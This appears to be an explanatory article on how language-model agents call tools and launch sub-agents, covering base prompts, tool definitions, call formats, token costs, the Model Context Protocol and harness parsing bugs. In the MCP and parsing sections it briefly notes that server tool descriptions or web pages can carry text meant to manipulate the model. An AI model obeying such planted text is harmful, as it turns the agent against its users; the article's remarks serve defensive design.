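# Language-model agents that search the web and launch sub-agents: how the prompt defines their tools and what goes wrong

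## What a tool-using agent is and how it came to launch others

A language model takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot run a search, open a web page or send a message on its own. An agent is a language model that an ordinary program runs in a loop. The model writes a request for an action, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Engineers call the program the harness and each available action, such as a web search, a tool. In many systems, one tool starts another agent, which does part of the job and sends back its answer.

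*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants the release years of five books: The Hobbit, The Lord of the Rings, Katabasis, The Book Thief and To Kill a Mockingbird. Four of these are old enough that their dates appear many times in any recent model's training text, though The Lord of the Rings came out in three volumes across 1954 and 1955, so its "release year" is open to interpretation. Katabasis, a novel by R. F. Kuang, came out in August 2025. If a model's training text ends before then, it contains at most an announcement of the book.

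Stojanovska and colleagues tested four models from 2025 on sets of questions about books, Nobel laureates, economic growth and commercial products. Each set had one version about facts from before the models' training cutoffs and one about later facts. Without tools, the models correctly answered an average of 53% of the older questions and 1% of the newer ones. A single agent with web search correctly answered 77% of the older questions and 75% of the newer ones.

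### The loop

Without its error handling, the loop is short:

```
context = base_prompt + user_request
repeat up to max_steps times:
    output = model(context)
    append output to context
    if output contains a tool call:
        result = run(tool name, arguments)
        append result to context
    else:
        return output            # the final answer
return "stopped: step limit reached"
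```

The context is all the text that the model can see at one step, and its maximum length is called the context window. The context opens with the base prompt (also called the system prompt), which the developer writes once and the harness places before every conversation. For the five books, the base prompt might state the job in a sentence or two and describe two tools: `web_search`, which takes a query and returns a list of titles, addresses and snippets, and `open_url`, which takes an address and returns the text of the page. Stojanovska and colleagues gave their agents much the same pair. The user's request follows the base prompt.

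In the Katabasis example, the model's first pass produces a line of reasoning and then a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and gives its arguments. (The book and its date are real, but the search results here are invented.) This call names `web_search` and gives the query "Katabasis release year". No search has run yet. The harness finds the call in the output, sends the query to a search engine and appends the response, called the tool result, to the context. Then it runs the model again on everything so far.

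Suppose the top results are all about katabasis as the Greek term for a journey to the underworld. Those results are now in the context, so the model can write a better second query, "Katabasis novel". This time one of the snippets comes from a publisher's page. The model's third output is an `open_url` call for that page, which gives the date, August 2025. On the fourth pass the model writes a call for the next book, and the loop continues. Once the context holds all five years, the model writes an answer with no tool call, and the loop returns that answer to the user.

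Only what is in the context carries over from one pass of the model to the next. If the harness cuts an old search result to save room, the model produces its next output without it. The model can write a tool call, but only the harness can run it. A call to a tool that does not exist only produces an error message, and the harness ends the run at the step limit whatever the model writes. Developers keep a full record of outputs, calls and results, called the trace, because an error in the final answer, such as a wrong year, rarely shows where the run went wrong.

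### When the tool is another agent

When the agent above starts on its fifth book, its context still contains the pages about the first four. If the pages for each book total 6,000 words (an invented figure), 24,000 of the words in its context are irrelevant to the fifth. The five lookups do not depend on one another, so a developer can run them separately.

To let an agent launch others, the developer adds one more tool, say `launch_agent`, whose main argument is a task message such as "Find the year in which the novel Katabasis first came out." When the model calls this tool, the harness starts the same loop a second time, with a new context that contains a base prompt and the task message. The second agent searches, reads and stops. The harness then adds its last output, the return message, to the first agent's context as an ordinary tool result.

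The orchestrator, or lead agent, receives the user's request, launches the other agents and writes the final answer. The agents it launches are sub-agents, which Stojanovska and colleagues call "executors" and other researchers call "workers" or "helpers". *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), which describes a system of agents for writing computer-checked mathematics, defines a sub-agent in a way that fits most systems: a separate session, launched for one task, with no access to the orchestrator's conversation. The sub-agent works only from what the orchestrator gives it.

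The orchestrator's view of its sub-agents is also limited. In the set-up that Stojanovska and colleagues tested, it received only each sub-agent's final answer, without the searches and pages behind it. This keeps the orchestrator's context short, but if a page failed to load, the orchestrator has no record of it unless the sub-agent reports it in that answer.

### Browser commands, worked examples, command lists

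OpenAI built an early version of the loop in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could send a query to the Bing search engine, follow a link by its number, find a phrase in the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage or end the session. The harness ignored any other output but still counted it toward the maximum number of actions, which was 100 in the team's evaluations.

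Before each step, WebGPT's harness wrote a new summary containing the question, the text at the current position in the page and a few other details. The model saw only this summary, so its context did not grow as it browsed, and the quote command also served as a way to take notes. When browsing ended, the harness gave the model the question and the saved quotations, and the model wrote its answer from those.

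Describing the commands to GPT-3 was not enough to produce this behaviour, because the model "does not know the format of valid commands", as Nakano and colleagues wrote. They therefore recorded about 6,000 sessions of people answering questions with the same browser and trained the model to imitate them. They also collected about 21,500 human comparisons of pairs of answers and used most of them to train a second model to score answers. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

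A year later, in *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used Google's PaLM-540B without further training. Instead, they put a few solved problems into the prompt, six for HotpotQA (questions whose answers draw on two or more Wikipedia passages) and three for Fever (claims to check against Wikipedia). The model could take three actions. Search returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, or five similar titles if there was no such article. Lookup returned the page's next sentence containing a given string. Finish submitted the answer.

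One of the worked examples concerns the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, and asks for the elevation range of the area its eastern sector extends into. The solver searches for the orogeny, looks up "eastern sector", finds that it extends into the High Plains and searches for those. Wikipedia has two regions of that name, so the solver searches again, this time for "High Plains (United States)", finds the range of 1,800 to 7,000 feet and finishes.

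ReAct added written reasoning between an agent's commands, which Yao and colleagues described formally. At step *t*, the agent's context contains all its observations and actions so far, *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), and the agent picks its next action *a*ₜ from a set *A* according to a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ). ReAct enlarges this set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *L* is called a thought. It changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation, so its only effect is to extend the context to *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

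ReAct's gains were modest. On HotpotQA, it got 27.4% of answers exactly right, against 25.7% when the model could take the same actions but wrote no thoughts. PaLM with no tools and no written reasoning got 28.7%, so access to Wikipedia did not by itself improve accuracy on this test. It did help on Fever, where ReAct scored 60.9% and PaLM alone scored 57.1%. The best HotpotQA score, 35.1%, came from having the model try ReAct first and, if it had no answer after seven steps, take a majority vote among 21 answers it had reasoned out from memory.

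Yao and colleagues also read 50 of the failed HotpotQA runs by hand. They attributed 47% of the failures to faulty reasoning, which included runs where the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. In another 23%, the search returned nothing useful.

Researchers disagree about whether the written thoughts explain ReAct's successes. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested variations of the prompts and concluded that performance on tasks such as AlfWorld, a text-based game, came from worked examples that closely resembled the problem being solved. Even replacing words with synonyms could hurt performance. If the same holds for search, six solved trivia questions in a prompt mostly teach a model to look up trivia, and a developer with a different task has to write different examples.

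A developer who goes by Significant Gravitas posted Auto-GPT on GitHub on March 30, 2023, according to Digital Trends' *What is Auto-GPT?*. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and its prompt was a page of rules and a numbered list of commands, with no worked examples. The copy in Weng's (2023) survey *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents* lists twenty commands, from "google" and "browse_website" to "send_tweet" and "do_nothing". The rules include "No user assistance" and "Exclusively use the commands listed in double quotes". The model had to write every reply in JSON, a strict notation for structured data, with one part for its thoughts (including a plan and some self-criticism) and one for the command and its arguments.

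Four of the twenty commands were for starting, messaging, listing and deleting other agents. The prompt described these agents as "GPT-3.5 powered Agents for delegation of simple tasks". To start one, Auto-GPT's code opened an empty message history, sent the model a prompt and returned the reply with a key number. To message it, the code added a line to that history and requested another reply. Unlike the sub-agents described above, these agents ran no loop and had no tools. If asked about Katabasis, such an agent could have answered only from what its model had learned in training, years before the book came out.

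Auto-GPT drew enormous attention but did little useful work. A reviewer at Tom's Hardware spent a couple of weeks with it and a similar program, BabyAGI, and could not find one practical use that either handled well. Weng's survey gives several reasons. Models made formatting errors, and when a reply could not be parsed, the agent did nothing at that step. Much of Auto-GPT's code was for parsing, including a function named `fix_json_using_multiple_techniques`. Models were also poor at changing a plan after an unexpected error. The context was short as well, and the prompt gave a limit of about 4,000 words and instructed the model to save important information to files. Once the record of a failed search has dropped out of the context, the same search is a reasonable next move, so the agent can keep repeating it until somebody stops it.

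Weng bases this diagnosis on demos and code and gives no counts, but it is consistent with the repetition that Yao and colleagues found when they read their failed runs. Another handicap was that the developers of Auto-GPT and BabyAGI trained no model of their own, as Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* points out. They called existing models through the public interface and relied on the prompt for everything that Nakano and colleagues had needed 6,000 demonstrations to teach.

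### Trained models and launch tools as products

Developers now train models to call tools. In June 2023, less than three months after Auto-GPT appeared, OpenAI announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that it had fine-tuned to return calls to functions a developer describes. Yao and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning helped smaller models use ReAct. When they only prompted PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct did worse than all three simpler methods they compared it with. After they fine-tuned the models on 3,000 ReAct traces that had ended in correct answers, ReAct did best of the four, and the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 62-billion-parameter model prompted with any of the methods.

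Launching sub-agents has also become a standard product feature, most visibly in coding assistants. Mistral Vibe, from the French company Mistral, has about the simplest version. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes a single `task` tool that builds a new agent loop, runs it to the end and returns its output to the parent. The parent waits for each task to finish, so tasks run one after another. The tool can launch only agent profiles tagged for this use, currently just `explore`, so that a parent cannot accidentally launch a sub-agent with permission to change files.

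Anthropic's Claude Code has several ways to run multiple agents. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists ordinary sub-agents, which start with a fresh context, and forks, which inherit everything the parent has seen. It also covers teams of agents that message one another and share a task list, and scripted workflows for dozens to hundreds of agents.

Some base prompts now provide different tools for kinds of launch that Auto-GPT treated as one. The orchestrator's prompt in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, has an `Agent` tool for sub-agents with different roles and an `AgentSwarm` tool for many sub-agents of one type that share a prompt template and differ only in the item they work on. `AgentSwarm` suits the five books because the same template can be used for each title.

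## Writing the base prompt: defining the tools and how to call them

A model's context contains a search tool's name, description and list of arguments as text, but not its code, which runs on a server. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that models rely entirely on these descriptions to choose tools. They found that some edits to a tool's description drastically increased how often models chose it.

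### What the model receives

Developers who use a commercial model rarely write all of this text themselves. With the Claude API, which programs use to send requests to Anthropic's models, a developer provides a name, a description and a schema for each tool. The schema is a machine-readable list of the tool's arguments and their types. Anthropic's servers then build the prompt.

Anthropic's *Define tools* shows the prompt template. It begins "In this environment you have access to a set of tools" and adds that the tools are for answering the user's question. Instructions for formatting calls come next, with text and numbers written as they are and lists and objects written as JSON. The tool definitions follow in JSON Schema, then the developer's system prompt, and finally the tool configuration. A developer who adds their own instructions for calling tools therefore gives the model two formats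 to choose between.

Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* documents an older format in which developers typed everything into the prompt. They defined each tool in XML, a notation that puts named tags around pieces of text. Each definition covered the tool's arguments, return values and possible errors. To call tools, the model wrote a block with one element for each call. The developer's program gave the API the block's closing tag as a stop sequence, a string that ends the model's output as soon as it appears. The program then ran the function and pasted the result into a separate block. Anthropic recommended no more than three to five tools with this format and now considers it less reliable than the new one. However, the current template includes a remark that the output need not be valid XML because a program extracts the calls by pattern matching, which suggests that Claude still writes something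 similar.

OpenAI published a third format, Harmony, on August 5, 2025, for its downloadable gpt-oss models. OpenAI warns that the models will not work correctly without it, so anyone who builds their own software to run them has to produce the format exactly. Every message has a role, and the roles are ranked, from highest to lowest, to resolve conflicting instructions: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. Tool results rank last, so in principle a sentence on a web page cannot override the user. The developer message holds the instructions and the tool definitions. *ChatML vs Harmony* describes the definitions as written in the style of the programming language TypeScript.

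According to OpenAI's guide, the model's messages go to one of three channels. Reasoning goes to "analysis", most tool calls go to "commentary", and the answer for the user goes to "final". A call also has a recipient, such as `functions.search`, and its arguments are in JSON. The result comes back as a message from that function to the assistant. A harness can therefore find a call by its recipient instead of searching the prose for tags. It should not treat everything on the commentary channel as a call, because the model sometimes uses that channel for messages to the user about its next step.

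Even published templates can contain errors. A post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, lists differences between the template distributed with gpt-oss-120b and OpenAI's specification, mostly in tool calling. When a model calls tools badly for no obvious reason, the developer should print the final text of the prompt and read it.

### A base prompt for the five books

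The prompt below is complete. It assumes a harness that reads plain-text commands, so it does not depend on any company's API.

```
You answer factual questions by looking things up on the web.
Today's date is December 5, 2026.

You have three tools. To use one, write its command on a line of
its own and stop. The result will appear below it.

search: QUERY
    Searches the web. Returns up to ten titles, addresses and short
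    excerpts, not whole pages. If the results are about something
    else, add the author's name or the word "novel" and try again.

open_url: ADDRESS
    Returns the text of one web page. Use an address from a search
    result or from the user, never one from memory.

call_subagent: TASK
    Starts another agent that has search and open_url, and returns
    its final answer. That agent sees only TASK, not this
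    conversation. Use it for a part of the request that needs many
    searches of its own, not for a single fact.

Rules:
1. Look up every date, even one you are sure of.
2. If a work came out in several parts, give the year of each part.
3. If three different searches for a fact fail, report "not found".
4. When you have every answer, write "answer:" and then one line per
   item, with the year and the address of the page that gives it.
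```

The first line states the job. The prompt includes the date because otherwise a model whose training text ends before August 2025 has no reason to think the book Katabasis is out. The harness should fill in the date at the start of every run.

The next paragraph of the prompt sets the call format. It includes "and stop" because a model that has just written a search call can easily go on to invent plausible results. Anthropic's old stop sequence prevented this mechanically, and a well-designed harness also cuts off the output after the first command.

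Each tool then gets a command and a description. The `search` description covers what the tool returns, what it doesn't return, and what to do when all the results are about the wrong subject, such as the Greek underworld. `open_url` is restricted because models can invent addresses that look real. The `call_subagent` description includes the fact that the sub-agent cannot see the conversation, which the orchestrator cannot get from anywhere else.

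Rule 1 is for the four older books, whose dates the model would otherwise probably give from memory. Rule 2 is for The Lord of the Rings. Rule 3 limits repeated searching. Rule 4 gives the harness a fixed word that marks the end of the run, and the addresses let the user check the years.

To use the same `search` tool through the Claude API, the developer would take its description and the call format out of the prompt and send this record:

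```json
{
  "name": "search",
  "description": "Searches the web. Returns up to ten titles, addresses and short excerpts, not whole pages. If the results are about something else, add the author's name or the word 'novel' and try again.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "query": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Search terms, e.g. Katabasis Kuang novel release date"
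      },
      "max_results": {
        "type": "integer",
        "description": "How many results to return, from 1 to 10. Default: 10."
      }
    },
    "required": ["query"]
  }
}
```

The description is unchanged. `"type": "object"` means that the arguments are a set of named values, and `properties` lists them with their types. Only `query` is required. The schema also defines a second argument, `max_results`, which the plain command would have needed a rule to separate from the query.

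### Plain text, XML, JSON or code

Plain commands are short and easy to read, but they become awkward when an argument runs over several lines, as a task message for a sub-agent often does. XML tags can enclose such text unchanged. In JSON, the model has to write every line break and quotation mark in the text as a special code.

In *Natural Language Tools*, Johnson, Pain and West (2025) report the best result for plain-language tool calls. They gave ten models messages to a customer-service bot and a mental-health bot and checked whether each model picked exactly the right tools. The models did so 69.1% of the time with their built-in structured calls, and 87.5% of the time when the prompt instead asked them to think, list every tool and write YES or NO after each. GPT-5 gained about 6 percentage points and Kimi K2 gained 50.

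The tools in this test took no arguments, however, and each trial was a single message. The plain-language prompt also made the model consider every tool by name, and this, rather than the notation, could account for much of the gain. Johnson and colleagues list it as one of five possible explanations.

JSON is less of a burden on a model than its reputation suggests, at least when the model isn't forced to produce valid JSON. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separated the effect of asking for JSON in the prompt from the effect of forcing it by blocking any output that would break the JSON grammar. On school mathematics problems, asking for JSON made little difference to accuracy, but forcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. These were answers to problems, not tool calls, but the difference between the two models is a good reason to test forced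 output on the model in question before relying on it.

The newest option is to have the model write its tool calls as code. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 309 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test with known correct calls. The models wrote JSON calls in one condition, and in the other they saw the same functions as Python definitions and wrote a short script that called them. Eleven of the 14 models did as well or better with code, and two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6 points.

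The other three models did much worse. GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0%, GPT-4.1 by about 20 points, and GPT-5.4-mini by about 24. All three wrote a backslash and the letter n where the script needed a real line break, although the prompt warned against this. Averaged over all 14 models, JSON scored slightly higher, at 78.6% to 77.0%. Patel and colleagues attribute the split between models to model generation, but GPT-5-nano, from August 2025, wrote working scripts and the newer GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, did not.

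The results also may not apply to web research, because the test's functions simply returned their own arguments. Where one call depended on another, the model worked out the intermediate value itself. An agent looking for Katabasis can't do that, because its second query depends on what the first one finds. Code has a clearer advantage when there are many independent calls. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote complete sets of up to 70 simultaneous JSON calls but failed at 100, where its scripts still worked. With fewer than about 26 calls, the scripts used more tokens (the word fragments that models process and companies bill for), so a search for five books is too small to benefit.

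Developers have also tried to save tokens by replacing JSON with something more compact. *Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) tested two such notations, TOON and TRON, on five model configurations. When the models only read TRON, it saved up to 27% of tokens, and the effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 14. Writing calls in the new notation was riskier. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B used 8% to 11% more tokens than with JSON, mainly because it tried again after each call that the harness could not parse.

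All of this favours the call format that the model's developer used in training. Some developers now train on several formats. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes training on nine combinations of definition and call formats so that the models would not depend on one syntax. The team chose Markdown, a simple text-formatting syntax, for its tool definitions because it took 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON.

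### How much to write about each tool

Anthropic's documentation calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool. It compares two versions of a tool named `get_stock_price`. The poor version's description is "Gets the stock price for a ticker." The good version's description adds when to use the tool and specifies that the ticker must belong to a company on a major US exchange, that the price is the latest trade in dollars, and that the tool returns nothing else about the company. The good version also explains the `ticker` argument with an example, AAPL for Apple.

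*Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case similar to the five books. The original description of a tool called `publication_year.find` covered only its purpose, which was to look up when a scientific work came out. An agent that had to date Newton's law of gravity entered "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title, but Newton published nothing with that title. When the description required the full title, the agent entered *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*.

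A controlled test by Liparulo and Pierri (2026) supports the advice. In *Benchmarking AI Agents for Hardware Design Automation via MCP Tool Calling*, they gave seven open models 14 tools for editing hardware designs, each described either in full or in one sentence. The one-sentence descriptions saved about 2,000 tokens but raised the share of failed calls for every model, roughly doubling it for most. The effect on how much of the work the models completed was less consistent, and two of the seven did best overall with the short descriptions.

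*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 856 tools that outside providers offer to agents. A panel of three language models found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions, and 56% did not make the tool's purpose clear. The entire description of PayPal's official invoice tool was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." After a model rewrote the descriptions to cover purpose, guidelines, limitations, arguments and examples, agents' task completion rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points. However, agents also took 67% more steps, and results got worse in about a sixth of the combinations of model and subject.

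The figure for extra steps may be unreliable, because Hasan and colleagues took the "before" results for three of the four models from an earlier study. They ran both versions only with Qwen3-Next-80B, which completed more tasks with the longer descriptions and took fewer steps, 7.0 on average against 9.5. The gains were large in finance, but in web searching one model improved, one stayed the same and two got worse. Longer descriptions may help less there because a search tool with one obvious argument needs little explanation.

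Rewriting a poor description can take little work. In Guo and colleagues' tests on requests that needed several tools, GPT-4.1 succeeded 33.5% of the time with the original descriptions and 41.5% after a model had rewritten them following general guidelines. A model trained specifically to rewrite descriptions raised this to 44.6%. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) reports the same pattern in a product in use, where a language model was told which requests had gone to the wrong tool and produced most of the available improvement in one rewrite.

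The Claude API also accepts sample inputs for each tool. A simple example takes roughly 20 to 50 tokens, and a complex one takes 100 to 200. Anthropic recommends examples mainly for nested or format-sensitive arguments. Hasan and colleagues found that removing examples from the full descriptions did no statistically significant harm.

Including whole worked tasks in the base prompt is risky, even though ReAct relied on them. When Liparulo and Pierri added some, five models' results barely changed, but the share of expected calls completed fell from 95.6% to 57.1% for Gemma 4 31B and from 73.1% to 17.9% for the smaller Gemma 4 E4B. Both models mostly stopped calling tools. For `search`, one sample query in the argument's description is enough.

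### How many tools, and when to use them

Anthropic advises developers to merge related tools, for example by replacing `create_pr`, `review_pr` and `merge_pr` with one tool that takes an `action` argument. The model then has fewer similar tools to confuse. But `search` and `open_url` are simpler as separate tools, because one needs a query and the other an address, and a merged tool's schema would have to make both optional. A developer has no reason to add separate `search_books` and `search_news` tools if one search engine covers both.

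Estimates of how many tools are too many vary widely. *TSCG* (2026), which proposes a more compact format for tool definitions, reports that accuracy for models of 4 to 14 billion parameters falls to between 0% and 49% with more than 15 tools. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude gets worse at choosing tools once it has 30 to 50 of them. But when Patel and colleagues padded the list to 128 tools, accuracy with JSON calls fell by only 2.3 points on average.

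The padding probably explains the difference, because those extra tools came from unrelated subjects and were easy to ignore. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy fell as the list grew or as similar tools were added. An agent with three search tools is likely to have more trouble than one with a single search tool and a hundred geometry tools.

A rule in the base prompt does not guarantee that the model will use a tool. In *CodeCompass* (2026), the prompt for a coding agent included an explicit instruction to call a certain tool before editing any file, but the agent never called it in 58% of runs. Those runs scored 80.2% on average, against 99.5% for runs that used the tool. The agent chose when to use the tool, so the tool may not account for the whole gap. A reformatted prompt closed the gap on tasks that needed the tool, but did not solve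 the problem on tasks about structural dependencies in the code, where the agent used the tool in none of 30 runs.

Models also often call a tool when they shouldn't. Liparulo and Pierri included 20 requests for which the model should call no tool. Gemma 4 31B correctly made no call on 80% of them, and GPT-OSS 20B on only 25%. This is why the description of `call_subagent` above covers when not to use it.

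With some models, a developer can force a tool call through an API setting. Anthropic's recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, reject requests that do this, so the wording of the prompt and the tool descriptions matters more for them. The harness can also reject any answer whose trace doesn't contain a search.

### The cost of a long tool list

The model processes its whole context again at every step, including the tool definitions. Anthropic's *Scale to many tools with tool search* estimates that definitions for 50 tools take up 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, or about 200 to 400 tokens per tool. At 300 tokens per tool, an agent with 40 tools would process 12,000 tokens of definitions at each step, and 240,000 over a run of 20 steps.

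Sub-agents multiply the token count. If the orchestrator launches five, each with the full tool list and each running for six steps, they add 5 × 6 × 12,000 = 360,000 tokens. If each had only `search` and `open_url`, they would add 18,000, assuming the same length per tool.

Caching lowers the price because the provider stores its processing of the start of the prompt and reuses it when the next request begins with exactly the same text. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal rate (an assumed figure, ignoring any charge for storage), the orchestrator's 20 steps cost as much as 12,000 + 19 × 1,200 = 34,800 ordinary tokens. A change near the beginning, such as a different order of tools, prevents reuse from that point on. Caching doesn't reduce the space the definitions occupy or the number of tools the model has to choose among.

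Loading definitions on demand addresses both. In Anthropic's version, the developer still sends all the definitions but marks most of them as deferred, and the API keeps those out of the context. The model starts with a tool for searching the catalogue and a few tools it often needs. When it searches, the API adds up to five matching definitions to the conversation by default, and they stay available for later steps. With 40 tools, the context might hold five definitions at the start and five more after a search, which take 3,000 tokens instead of the 12,000 needed for all 40. In Anthropic's example, the definitions for a set-up connected to five outside services take about 55,000 tokens. Anthropic says that loading on demand typically reduces the tokens used for definitions by over 85%.

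New tool definitions must be added without changing the cached beginning of the context, or the cache becomes invalid. OpenAI's *Tool search*, available for GPT-5.4 and later models, adds them at the end of the context. Anthropic inserts them at the point in the conversation where the model found them, which also keeps the beginning unchanged.

Loading tools on demand adds a round trip for each search, and Anthropic considers loading everything at the start usually faster with fewer than about ten tools. The model can also fail to find the right tool. Anthropic's search looks for matches in tool names, descriptions and arguments, so a tool whose description lacks the obvious words may never turn up. An unsuccessful search returns an empty list with no error. Anthropic suggests putting likely keywords in the descriptions and naming the available tool categories in the system prompt.

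### The Model Context Protocol

Lists of 40 or more tools are common partly because tools have become easy to add. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard way for one program to offer tools to another. Someone who has written a search tool can put it on an MCP server, and any harness that supports the protocol can use it. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* reports that the automation company Zapier alone offers a catalogue of 30,000 tools.

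According to the draft specification in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the harness sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, description and input schema. The harness puts these into the model's context like any other tool definitions. When the model writes a call, the harness sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns the result. Under the specification, servers should also list their tools in a stable order, which keeps the cache valid.

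With MCP, whoever runs the server writes part of the base prompt. Hasan and colleagues collected their 856 tools from MCP servers and found no significant difference in quality between official and community ones. If two servers both offer a tool named `search`, the specification suggests that the harness add a prefix identifying the server. The prefix should not be the server's name for itself, because another server may use the same one. A server can also change its list of tools later, or include text meant to manipulate the model. It is safest to read the definitions before connecting a server and to load only the tools the job needs. Anthropic shows how to do the latter for Google Drive, loading the file search from the start and deferring the server's other tools.

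## Turning the model's text into an executed call

The harness runs ordinary code between a tool call and its result, and some failures that look like model confusion turn out to be bugs in that code.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose the agent looking for Katabasis runs on the Claude API. The model writes a call to `search` and stops. Anthropic's servers parse the output and send the developer's program a response with the stop reason `tool_use`, which contains this block (the identifier is invented):

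```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_07",
  "name": "search",
  "input": {"query": "Katabasis novel", "max_results": 5}
}
```

If the developer hosts the model, the serving software does this parsing. If the prompt uses plain-text commands, as the base prompt above does, the developer's own code looks for a line that starts with `search:`, `open_url:` or `call_subagent:`.

The harness then checks the name and the arguments and runs the function:

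```
for each call in the output:
    if call.name is not in tools:
        result = error("no such tool; the tools are ...")
    else if call.input does not fit the tool's schema:
        result = error("what is missing or wrong")
    else:
        result = run(call.name, call.input)   # may also be an error
    store result under call.id
append all results to context
```

The schema check covers only the form of the arguments. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes this "interface validity" from "execution validity", which is whether the call can run. A correctly formatted web address passes the check even if the page no longer exists, and the harness can detect this only by requesting the page.

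The result goes back in a `tool_result` block that repeats the call's identifier, with `is_error` set to true if the call failed. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the API rejects the request if any text in the message comes before these blocks.

### Several calls at once

For the five books, the model can write five `search` calls in one output, each with its own identifier. According to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, Claude models since Claude 4 do this by default, and the harness may run the calls together or one after another. Searches only read data, so running them together is usually safe and saves time. Calls that change data may have to run in order.

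Every call needs a result, even one that the harness skipped. If the harness stopped after the second search failed, it should return error results for the other three, with a short message such as "Not executed: the preceding search failed." The identifiers let the model match results to calls. If a result is missing, the API rejects the next request, as Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* explains, so the run stops before the model receives any of the other results.

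The results of parallel calls also belong in a single message. Anthropic warns that sending them separately teaches Claude, through the conversation history, to avoid parallel calls. A developer whose tools cannot handle simultaneous calls can turn off parallel calling with `disable_parallel_tool_use`.

### How a call goes wrong

| Failure | How it shows in the trace | What the harness can do |
|---|---|---|
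| Malformed syntax | A parser error, or text that resembles a call with no result after it | Send the model the parser's error |
| Invented tool name | A well-formed call to a tool that is not on the list | Return an error that lists the real tools |
| Missing argument | `open_url` with no address | Return an error that names the argument |
| Guessed argument | An address that appears nowhere earlier in the context | Compare the address with earlier text before opening it |
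| Call printed as the answer | The run ends early and the user sees a raw call | Search every supposed answer for call syntax |
| Announced call that never comes | "I'll look that up now", then the end of the output | Ask for the call again, a limited number of times |

Sometimes a tool call seems malformed only because the parser is too strict. Parsing code in llama.cpp, a program for running downloadable models on one's own computer, once expected JSON to follow its opening tag immediately, so it failed when models put a line break there, as they often do. A contributor's fix, llama.cpp's *chat-parser*, skips the blank space. Another fix, llama.cpp's *Fix XML parser whitespace handling for non-string parameter types*, deals with line breaks around the number 42. They made the parser read the number as text, so the function would have received the wrong type even though the model had written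 the right value.

The best-documented case concerns Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, running on the serving software vLLM. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes sending it Moonshot's test set, which should have produced more than 1,200 tool calls. Only 218 valid ones came out. There were three bugs:

- vLLM dropped a setting that adds the marker opening the assistant's turn. Without the marker, the model carried on the conversation as plain text and never began a reply.
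- vLLM converted empty text fields into lists, and the prompt template printed the lists' code into the prompt.
- The parser expected identifiers such as `functions.search:2`. When the model wrote `search:2`, the parser crashed and discarded a usable call.

After fixes, mostly to the template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 out of 1,325. Many of the remaining errors were a mild form of inventing tool names, in which the model called tools that appeared in the chat history, such as an image generator, but were not available in the current request.

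For its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot AI sent the same 4,000 requests to companies that host its models. In the results for November 15, 2025, between 72% and 100% of Kimi K2's tool calls fitted their schemas, depending on the host. Six hosts, including vLLM, scored between 72% and 76%. Moonshot's own service blocks calls to undeclared tools as the model writes them. vLLM did not do this at the time, and the same gap may explain the other five hosts' low scores.

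Printed calls are harder to notice because they cause no error. The user report *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent* describes an agent, built with the library LangChain, that searched a software manual. The agent worked when a question needed only a couple of calls. When a question needed about five or more, it would eventually print a call in OpenAI's Harmony format as plain text, which LangChain treated as the final answer.

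The user traced this to the model putting the call on the "analysis" channel, which is for reasoning, and wrote a fallback that rebuilds the call from the function name and JSON in the text. Other users had the same problem, one after updating LangChain, and disagreed about whether the library or the model was at fault. Finding calls by their recipient would avoid the problem. Such a fallback should read only the model's output, because a web page can contain the same syntax.

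A turn can also end early when the model announces a tool call but doesn't make it. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a response indicates a tool call but contains none, Claude Code asks the model for the call up to two more times, then ends the turn with the message "The model's tool call could not be parsed (retry also failed)." If the connection breaks after the model has completed a call, Claude Code keeps what arrived, runs the completed calls and continues from their results, because repeating the request could run the same call twice.

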